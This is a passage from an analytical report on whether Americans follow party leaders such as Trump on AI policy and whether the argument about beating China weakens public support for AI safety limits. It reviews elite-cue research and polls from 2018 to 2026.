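The finding that people who knew little followed Trump most readily is compatible with Zaller's model, in which attentive people follow their party's line most closely. An experiment gives everyone the message, so the chance of receiving it is close to 100% and only acceptance can vary. Less informed Republicans may not have noticed that a liberal position clashed with their party's usual views. Outside an experiment, many of them would never have heard the statement. Experiments of this kind therefore show how far inattentive people could follow a leader, which is probably further than they usually do.

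Barber and Pope studied mostly domestic issues, but cues also work on long-standing foreign commitments. Alley (2023) ran two experiments on military alliances and divided each party's supporters into four wings by how isolationist and how militant they were. Cues from a party's own leaders shifted opinion in at least three of its four wings, which Alley classed as extensive influence, although they did not change some individuals' views.

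A pact on AI might also need an international body to check compliance, and leaders can affect how people see such bodies. In *Legitimacy Politics. Elite Communication and Public Opinion in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) used survey experiments in several countries to test how messages from different elites change people's confidence in international organisations. National governments and civil-society groups had more influence than the organisations had when defending themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If the same holds for an AI inspectorate, its opponents would sway the public more easily than its defenders would.

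### Values, peers and facts

The public can be divided on foreign policy even when leaders agree, which suggests that people don't simply follow them. During the Gaza conflict of July 2014, leading Democrats and Republicans both defended Israel, and the Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas, but ordinary Americans were divided. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, used this case to argue that information does not have to come from leaders. People may know little about foreign affairs, but they can apply their general values to new events, and they also listen to one another.

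Kertzer and Zeitzoff tested the argument in five survey experiments and found that cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from political elites. One question was about American compliance with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a body that few people have heard of. According to the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, support for compliance rose when people were told that other respondents generally favored it, and fell when they were told that others opposed it. The effect of party leaders varied widely from issue to issue. Trump voters cared much less than others about what party elites in Washington thought. This is compatible with Barber and Pope's result, since a voter can ignore most of the party's senators and still follow Trump.

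Peers may not be an independent source, however. A man who adopts his neighbour's view of China may be getting a senator's view second-hand, and conversation would then spread elite cues to people who never watch the news. But peers' views can also counter a leader's. Judging by Kertzer and Zeitzoff's evidence, a headline reporting that most Americans are worried about AI could make more readers worry, whatever the president says.

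People also use facts when they have them. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) ran two experiments in which participants could learn what a policy would do as well as which party supported it. The details of the policy affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cue did, and the cue did not stop them from thinking about the policy. But Bullock also notes that people rarely have even modest information about policies, so they may often follow their party because they know little else about a policy.

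Elite cues influence people less when they doubt the motive behind them. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people followed their party much less after learning that it had taken its position because of lobbyists or campaign donors.

International law can also offset leaders' influence on public opinion. Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim, in *Rulers or Rules?* (2019), told people in the United States, Australia and India about restrictions on refugees that their governments backed. Learning that a restriction probably broke international law reduced support for it slightly, by at most 10 points, and the government's endorsement did not cancel the effect. If a country signed an AI treaty, its public might therefore be slightly less willing to support a later leader who wanted to break it.

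### The cues that leaders choose not to give

Studies of real speeches have another problem. Politicians tend to avoid positions they expect voters to reject, so a researcher who compares speeches with later polls sees mostly the cues that had a good chance of working. Such studies will therefore make leaders look more persuasive than they are. Zaller came to think his own book had neglected this problem.

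Vietnam is Zaller's best example of the power of cues, but public opinion also constrained leaders there. Congress authorised force in 1964 with only two votes against, and the show of unity helped win over the public. Yet in 1963 President Kennedy had privately told a journalist, "We don't have a prayer of staying in Vietnam," adding that he could not give the territory up to the communists and then get re-elected. According to Zaller, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, had the same fear. Both were skilled politicians who might have tried to persuade the public to accept the loss, but neither thought it would work. In this case opinion ruled out withdrawal, although polls at the time did not show so deep a commitment to Vietnam.

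The two presidents feared what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion, the view that voters will hold later, often at the next election, after a policy has had its effects and the other party has attacked it. Ordinary polls measure it badly. In 1988, only 18% of Americans wanted to send troops if Iran attacked Saudi Arabia. In 1990, with Iraqi forces in neighbouring Kuwait, more than 75% favoured sending troops to protect Saudi Arabia. People answered sincerely in 1988, but they could not predict how they would feel in a crisis.

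Politicians sometimes act against the polls because they expect other leaders to change voters' minds. In September 2002, Gallup found that 79% of Americans favoured invading Iraq if the United Nations supported it, but only 37% if the UN opposed it. Despite this preference for UN backing, a Democratic strategist told the Washington Post that every House Democrat in a close race planned to vote for President Bush's resolution, which did not require UN approval. They expected Republicans to call them weak and feared that voters would agree. A president considering limits on AI would similarly have to guess how voters would react if China then pulled ahead.

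A cue that changes people's opinions may not change their votes. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found strong evidence that presidents and candidates can get their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues, but that these supporters gave their new opinions little weight when they voted. Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, so the opinions may affect votes more later. If they do not, a leader who persuades voters not to worry about AI may change what they tell pollsters more than what they would punish him for when they vote.

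### Where cues should matter most

Together, the findings suggest that a party leader's cue should move people most when an issue is new, the parties' positions are clear and people have little experience of their own. On a new issue, people have few considerations in mind, so one more makes a large difference. When the parties' positions are clear, people know which messages to accept. And if they have never dealt with the matter themselves, they can't check what they hear against their own experience.

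Abortion is close to the opposite extreme. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels examined interviews with the same Americans in 1982 and 1997. Views on abortion were nearly as stable over the fifteen years as party loyalty, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively (1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position). When the parties took opposite sides, some people, especially women and well-informed men, were more likely to change parties than to change their minds. Syria was a milder case of the same thing, since Americans had not lived through that war but had lived through two similar ones.

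When an issue is new, the parties may have no settled positions, and experts of any kind can persuade people on both sides, as with China's currency. Once leaders divide, the most attentive voters sort themselves into camps, neutral experts lose much of their influence, and people grow surer of opinions they have thought about less. Guisinger and Saunders point out that publicising an issue can itself cause this division, and that anyone who wants to stop an expert view from spreading would do well to polarise it. An opponent of limits on AI might therefore only need to convince half the country that the limits were the other party's idea, without having to persuade everyone that the technology was safe.

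## Do Americans follow their party leaders on AI?

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight tested whether naming a politician changed support for an AI proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who usually votes with the Democrats, had suggested that AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), the 1,690 respondents were randomly assigned to read a question that linked the plan to Sanders or one that didn't mention him. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%.

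Verasight published no significance test. As a rough test, if Republicans made up 40% of the sample, about 340 of them read each version, and a gap of 9 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. The 11-point drop among Republicans is therefore probably real, though its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. The 5-point drop in the whole sample is borderline. On the same assumption, the Republican drop alone would lower total support by more than 4 points, so Sanders's name seems to have added almost no support among other respondents. Democratic support had little room to rise, since 82% of Democrats backed the plan when it carried no name.

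This looks like the cap-and-trade experiment, in which a Republican endorsement drove Democrats away. However, taking half of a company's stock raises questions about property, which the parties disagreed about long before AI. Attaching a politician's name might reduce support less for a proposal to test models. The experiment also doesn't show whether Republicans would follow Trump, because people can reject an opponent's position without adopting their own leader's.

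People usually hear a politician's name together with an argument, so separating the effects of the two takes a more elaborate experiment. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment that randomly varied both the content and the source of messages about AI in a representative American survey. The messages dealt with racial bias in decision-making, automation at work and the social effects of large language models. None of these themes concerns China or the loss of human control, and the abstract gives no results.

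*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. The researchers surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, some nationally and the rest in six states. They showed people quotations from five prominent figures in random order, without naming the speakers.

| Speaker, whose name respondents did not see | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
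|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The US must help its companies win by clearing away red tape | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

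Each speaker had a different message and the names were hidden, so the figures allow only a loose comparison of the messages. Few people would object to the Pope's sentence about moral discernment, which commits nobody to a particular rule. Sacks's statement comes closest to rivalry framing. Only 21% disagreed with it, and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. A leader whom this undecided group trusted might have moved many of them, but this test could not show it.

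### How AI could become a party issue

Voters can follow a party line on AI only if their party has one, and for several years many American politicians had no party line on the issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2%. They also traced how laws regulating AI had passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both the survey and the legislative histories pointed to broad support from both parties.

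The low response rate is a weakness, although the sample resembled state legislators as a whole, with slightly too many Republicans. The choice of laws may be a bigger weakness, because all of them had passed, and the case studies would therefore miss any bill that party conflict had killed.

Jacobson and colleagues describe four possible triggers that can make a new issue partisan:

1. Competing definitions of the problem. A legislator who sees AI as a threat to civil rights will want different laws from one who sees a contest with foreign powers.
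2. The choice of policy tool. A task force to study AI offends hardly anyone, while a powerful new regulator revives old arguments about the size of government.
3. The people who take part. Academics whom both parties trusted helped to keep them together, whereas civil-rights groups or technology executives can provoke one side.
4. The policy area to which the issue becomes attached. Parties already have fixed positions in some areas, such as criminal justice, and bring those positions with them.

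The fourth trigger gives campaigners some control, because they can try to place an AI law in a policy area where the parties rarely fight. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". They cite earlier research in which local officials from both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters, while other researchers found party divisions over consumer protection. A rule about checking AI models might therefore fare better if presented as disaster planning than as consumer protection, even if its text hardly changed.

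This early agreement weakened as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. A pact with China would face all four triggers at once. One side could call it protection against a dangerous technology and the other a gift to a rival. It would need binding limits, its best-known supporters might include technology executives, and it would fall under foreign policy, where the two parties' voters already disagree about working with other countries.

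Either party could end up on either side of the AI debate. According to research that Jacobson and colleagues cite, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of developing AI in 2019.

### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, a modest gap of 12 points (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The researchers concluded that the parties agreed, and found that party made no significant difference after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology can remove much of the difference that party would otherwise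 explain.

The Pew Research Center's data are more useful because it has asked the same question repeatedly. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in June 2025. The Republican share had fallen from 59% in 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023.

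Trump returned to office between the last two readings. His enthusiasm for AI may have made some Republicans less worried and some Democrats more worried. But three-quarters of the rise in Democrats' worry had happened by 2023, under a Democratic president, so opposition to Trump's policy cannot explain most of it.

In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Trump had just taken office, so people were probably judging his government as much as any AI policy. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a similar divide in January 2026, when 36% of voters overall, but 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Majorities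 of both parties distrusted China to regulate AI, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats in the Pew survey.

Democrats and Republicans hold similar views on AI safety in general. In Verasight's June survey, 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models. The same month, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 83% of Democratic voters and 77% of Republican voters in a May 2026 poll said regulation should put the public interest first, rather than innovation.

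In the same Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Voters as a whole split 51% to 49%.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said in June 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Trump had spoken of a race for "global dominance" in AI. His Democratic predecessor, Joe Biden, had also stressed keeping the technology away from China, so the two parties' leaders differed more in tone than in whether they saw a rival. Age divided people more than party did, with 56% of those aged 65 and over rating American leadership that highly, compared with 26% of those under 30. Trump's speeches to Republicans would not easily explain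 this 30-point gap.

In late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to make human control of AI and the protection of workers high priorities (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Republicans cared more about competing with countries such as China, according to the Los Angeles Times.

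The table below ranks these results by the size of the gap. The questions and samples differ, so the order does not show change over time.

| What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Independent experts should review powerful models | Verasight, June 2026 | 91% | 87% | 4 |
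| The public interest should come before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| The government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| They trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
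| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Democrats and Republicans nearly agree that AI should be safe. They are about 20 points apart on how fast it should develop, whether America must lead and whether to work with other governments, and mutual restraint depends on these questions. A president could therefore have support from both parties for testing AI models domestically but lose many Republicans by negotiating limits with other governments.

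Neither party yet has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An NBC News poll six months earlier used different wording and had a similar result. According to The Washington Times (2026), 33% of voters thought both parties were handling AI policy inadequately, and another 24% saw little difference between them. Voters who trust neither party on AI have less reason to follow either party's lead.

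### Republicans who disagree with Trump

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026, seems to show Republicans defying their president. Asked what they prioritised most in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. The results sheet lists neither a sponsor nor a polling company, so the figures deserve some caution, but the 73% is close to the 77% of Republicans who put the public interest first in the Fox News poll.

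Many of these Republicans didn't know that they disagreed with Trump. When the survey asked what he prioritised, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Depending on how much the group who put safety first overlapped with the group who believed Trump put innovation first, between 15% and 42% of Republicans knowingly disagreed with him.

In Zaller's terms, Trump's message had not reached many of the people most likely to accept it. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% had no view of it. Some may have assumed a president they liked agreed with them. Others may have noticed that his administration had restricted new models and reasonably concluded that he cared about safety. If he spent months making his opposition to a slowdown clear, the 73% might fall.

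Most Republicans also backed a cautious AI policy that a poll linked to Trump. In May 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It told them that Trump was considering a plan for the federal government to test advanced AI systems before their release, and 77% supported the plan while 13% opposed it (ARI's *National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Everyone in the poll heard Trump's name, so the results can't show how much it increased support. But in Verasight's survey, 87% of Republicans wanted independent reviews of powerful models, in response to a question that did not rely on his endorsement. The two questions are too different for a precise comparison, but Republicans evidently did not need Trump's endorsement to favour testing.

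The clearest disagreement has been over state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into Trump's tax and spending bill. Republican voters opposed the ban by 50% to 31% in a poll by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned against it (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump later signed an executive order directing his advisers to propose a light national framework for AI.

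Toscano and Stone tested whether a candidate's position on this kind of policy would affect votes. They showed each respondent a random combination of a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether it made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who would hold AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed them. Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports about changing their votes should be treated with some skepticism. Respondents also weren't told what Trump thought of the candidate, which voters in a real primary would almost certainly know.

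Republican voters may still have taken cues from Republican leaders other than Trump. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the ban on state laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida tried to pass an AI "bill of rights", and the Trump administration clashed with Utah Republicans over an AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters were largely "not buying this idea" that no regulation was best. A Florida Republican who disagrees with Trump may be following DeSantis, in which case cues still matter but no single leader controls them.

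Company heads who warn about AI are at a disadvantage because many Americans doubt their companies' motives. In Verasight's survey, only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that warnings by prominent figures, including a widely publicised statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, had increased public interest in regulation. Both findings predate Amodei's essay of September 2026. They also concern trust in proposals and interest in regulation rather than fear of AI, so a warning could still have frightened people who distrusted the person giving it.

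### Why a party gap is not enough

Researchers sometimes treat differences of opinion between parties' supporters as a sign that leaders are shaping opinion. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Green supporters in Germany and Democrats in the United States were more likely than other parties' supporters to want AI systems moderated for safety, bias and other reasons. This matched what politicians in those parties said, which the researchers took as evidence that politicians' signals help shape public attitudes.

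Americans may be following their party leaders on AI, but the same partisan pattern would appear if they weren't. People who worry about discrimination tend to join parties that promise to fight it, and they may bring the same worry to AI. Politicians may also have adopted their positions on AI because their voters already held them. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes voters as already sorting themselves into opposing camps on AI, in line with their broader political beliefs. If so, the camps could form before either party's leaders had said much about AI.

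The partisan gap on AI may also reflect who belongs to each party. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had come to view AI more positively over the previous year, and suggested that Trump's enthusiasm might be reassuring his supporters. It also noted that younger voters lean towards the Democrats and that many fear AI will take entry-level jobs. According to The Washington Times (2026), the same series of polls showed that the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but very different views two years later. The timing fits Trump's return to office, but it also fits AI's growing threat to young people's careers over those two years.

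A partisan gap can widen even when nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose 54 out of 100 Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and ten of those 54 start calling themselves independents because Trump's position annoys them. In the next poll, 44 of the remaining 90 Republicans, or 49%, think AI is developing too fast. This 5-point drop looks as though Trump persuaded some Republicans, but it comes entirely from the ten who stopped identifying with the party.

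Agreement between ordinary Democrats and Republicans is just as hard to interpret, since both parties' leaders may have said much the same thing, or few people may have heard them say anything.

### Asking the same people twice

Interviews with the same people before and after a leader takes a position can rule out several of these explanations. Suppose that a pollster had interviewed 1,000 Republicans in August 2026, before Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, and had gone back to them in October. Each time, the pollster asked whether AI was developing too fast and what Trump thought about slowing it down. In this invented example, the results might look like this:

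| Republicans who | Number | Said "too fast" in August | Said "too fast" in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already knew in August that Trump opposed slowing down | 300 | 48% | 46% |
| Learned it by October | 300 | 58% | 43% |
| Still did not know in October | 400 | 55% | 52% |

Ordinary polls would show only that overall support for the view had fallen from 54% to about 48%. The repeated interviews show that people who had just learned Trump's position accounted for most of the fall. Their support dropped by 15 points, compared with 2 or 3 among the others over the same two months. The pollster would also have kept track of anyone who stopped calling themselves a Republican, so the loss of dissatisfied supporters could not explain the drop.

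If voters who learned Trump's position still said that AI was developing too fast, but approved of him less than before, that would suggest they were judging him by their own view of AI. This would be much worse news for a president who opposes restraint than a poll showing that his voters are worried.

Some doubt would remain because people who learned Trump's position probably followed the news more closely, so they may also have heard more about Amodei's essay, the White House accord or the talks with China. Comparing Republicans with Democrats who also learned his position would help. If both groups became less worried, reassuring news would be a likely cause. If Republicans became less worried and Democrats became more worried, people would probably be reacting to Trump himself. In October, the pollster could also show Trump's words to a random half of the sample before asking about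 AI, then survey everyone again a few months later to see whether any effect had lasted.

The AP-NORC poll cannot replace the second round of such interviews because it measured opinion only once, from September 24 to 28, while Trump was still arguing against a slowdown. It found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump could have had no effect on that share, or it could have fallen from, say, 65% a month earlier.

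## Does the argument about beating China change what people want?

American politicians often cite competition with China to argue against rules for AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that talk of an arms race has discouraged regulation in the United States and left international initiatives with little more than statements of principle. But lawmakers may be easier to persuade than voters, and the third condition for mutual restraint is that voters still support slowing down after hearing this argument.

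Researchers have tested this in two ways. In a survey experiment, they show the argument to a random part of the sample and compare its answers with everyone else's. In a trade-off question, they build the argument into the question by asking everyone to choose between two goals, such as AI safety and a lead over China. Only the experiment can show whether the argument changed people's answers. A trade-off question shows what people choose once they have heard the argument, and the result depends heavily on how researchers describe the two goals.

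### An experiment from 2018

The best-known experiment is now old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Three other groups of about 500 people each read one further message:

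- The nationalist message reported that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest far more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo in which a national security official claimed that China had the basic components for winning the race.
- The arms-race-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
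- The common-humanity message opened with the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The table groups people who agreed strongly or somewhat, and likewise those who disagreed, using results from GovAI (2019).

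| Message | Agreed with investing more | Disagreed | Agreed with cooperating | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Arms-race risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The exception was the message about the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. The share of people who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points. The 27% refers to the average rating on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, people who answered "don't know" were given the average rating of the whole sample. Calculated this way from the published tables, the average was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 among people who read the message.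 That is a 27% drop, but only about a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points.

Even this small effect is uncertain. The researchers made six comparisons, testing three messages against the control group on two statements. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. The common-humanity group read the same warning about uncontrollable weapons but did not become less keen on military spending. Musk's remark about world war may explain the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning. Luck may also have exaggerated the effect.

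The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. Rivalry framing could still have an effect, because the control group had also just read that the two countries were in an arms race. The experiment therefore shows only how little a longer argument added for people who had already read the short version. To measure the effect of the short version, the researchers would have needed another group that read nothing about China.

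Many people saw no conflict between wanting more military AI and wanting cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.06 in the control group and −0.12 among those who read about the risks of an arms race, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. It would have been close to −1 if everyone who wanted more military AI had rejected cooperation. A president could therefore have pleased many of the same people by expanding military AI and by negotiating.

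People who fear AI may still want their own army to use it. In a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The survey cannot show why, but people who think a technology is dangerous may be especially worried that only the other side will have it.

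A frightening scenario can also make cooperation seem more likely. In an informal pilot with 42 members of an online group interested in AI, about half read a scenario in which they were president, a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself, and advisers recommended a military strike. Those participants then put the chance that the US and China would ever jointly and robustly pause AI development at 19%, compared with 13% among the others. Their estimates for three other kinds of cooperation were 5 to 9 points higher. But the sample was very small and unusual, and participants estimated what would happen rather than saying what they wanted. More than a third of those who read the scenario authorised the strike.

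### How the wording changes the choice

Most of the evidence since 2018 comes from trade-off questions. Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December what the top priority of American AI policy should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, which makes a deliberate slant less likely.

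In April 2026 the polling company Change Research put the trade-off more bluntly, and a majority of the 2,702 registered voters it surveyed preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. The company's summary gives neither the exact question nor the size of the majority, so this result is hard to compare with others.

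Other polls had sponsors with a stake in the debate. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024 and gave the results to TIME. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants to strengthen America's position in technology, on a poll that Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling initiative linked to former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same question twice in May 2024, before and after raising the subject of China. It published the results in *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024).

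The table's last column leaves out anyone who chose neither option, because some polls made it much easier than others to answer "don't know".

| Survey | Option for speed | Option for caution | Speed | Caution | Caution, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer safety rules | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower | 9% | 80% | 90% |
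| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others | Careful development to address risks at home | 19% | 80% | 81% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Promote innovation | Protect the public interest | 19% | 80% | 81% |
| America's New Majority Project, first time | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | Put limits on its development | 19% | 66% | 78% |
| TIME, June 2024 | Build powerful AI fast to outpace China | Use America's advantage to stop any country building it, through safety restrictions and testing | 23% | 50% | 68% |
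| America's New Majority Project, second time | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | Put limits on its development | 33% | 50% | 60% |

The cautious option wins in every poll, whoever paid for it, but the margins vary widely, partly because the polls offered different options.

The December Fox News question didn't mention any downside to caution. Hardly anyone objects to being careful, and voters could choose careful development while still expecting America to stay ahead. The May question mentioned innovation instead of the lead over China, and the split was the same, 80% to 19%. If mentioning China were a powerful argument for speed, more voters should have chosen speed in December than in May. But the two questions differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

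The Gallup question did give a drawback for each option, and an even larger share chose caution. But it combined AI safety with data security, which may have attracted people who mainly wanted companies to protect their personal data. It also didn't name China, so respondents may not have thought about losing the lead to a rival.

The AI Policy Institute's wording presented caution as a way of dealing with rivals. In one question, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The institute described this approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The cautious option in the institute's question in the table goes further, with the United States using its lead to stop everyone else. A voter who wanted permanent American dominance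 could choose that option, so the 50% who chose it may not all have wanted shared limits.

Even the phrase "losing the lead" can mean different things to different people. In June 2026, only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, according to the Pew Research Center. Someone who believes China already leads gives up little by accepting rules that might make America lose its lead. None of the questions mentioned that the Chinese public might also want limits, although *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that China had some of the highest support for regulating AI among seven countries.

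Some polls that seem to offer a trade-off don't make people choose. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with an interest in copyright protection. More people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology, but a person can hold both views, and many do. According to Swartz, a Change Research survey in March 2025 found majorities for stricter rules at home, for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's progress.

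Earlier questions may also have affected answers in the March survey. Change Research (2025) recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, and asked them more than forty questions, many about Trump's conduct in office, before asking about AI and China. People already thinking about what they disliked in Trump's government may have been less receptive to an argument he often makes.

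### Before and after hearing about China

America's New Majority Project came closest to measuring how much the argument changes opinion. It asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limited its development. It then told them that slowing down could make China and the Chinese Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid development in the United States was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Of these voters, 43% chose Chinese leadership, 36% chose rapid development and 22% didn't know. The poll then asked whether they trusted the party to obey an agreement, and repeated the original question.

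| Voters | Speed, first time | Speed, second time | Limits, first time | Limits, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 33% | 66% | 50% |
| Republicans | 19% | 35% | 66% | 50% |
| Democrats | 24% | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| Independents | 14% | 26% | 67% | 51% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | 73% | 52% |
| Generation X | 16% | 36% | 65% | 46% |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
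| Generation Z | 34% | 35% | 55% | 53% |

Support for speed rose by 14 points and support for limits fell by 16, cutting the lead for limits from 47 points to 17. More people still favored limits, but a politician looking at the second set of answers would see a much more divided public. In its advice on using the data, America's New Majority Project claims only that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" and concedes that rapid development remains a minority position.

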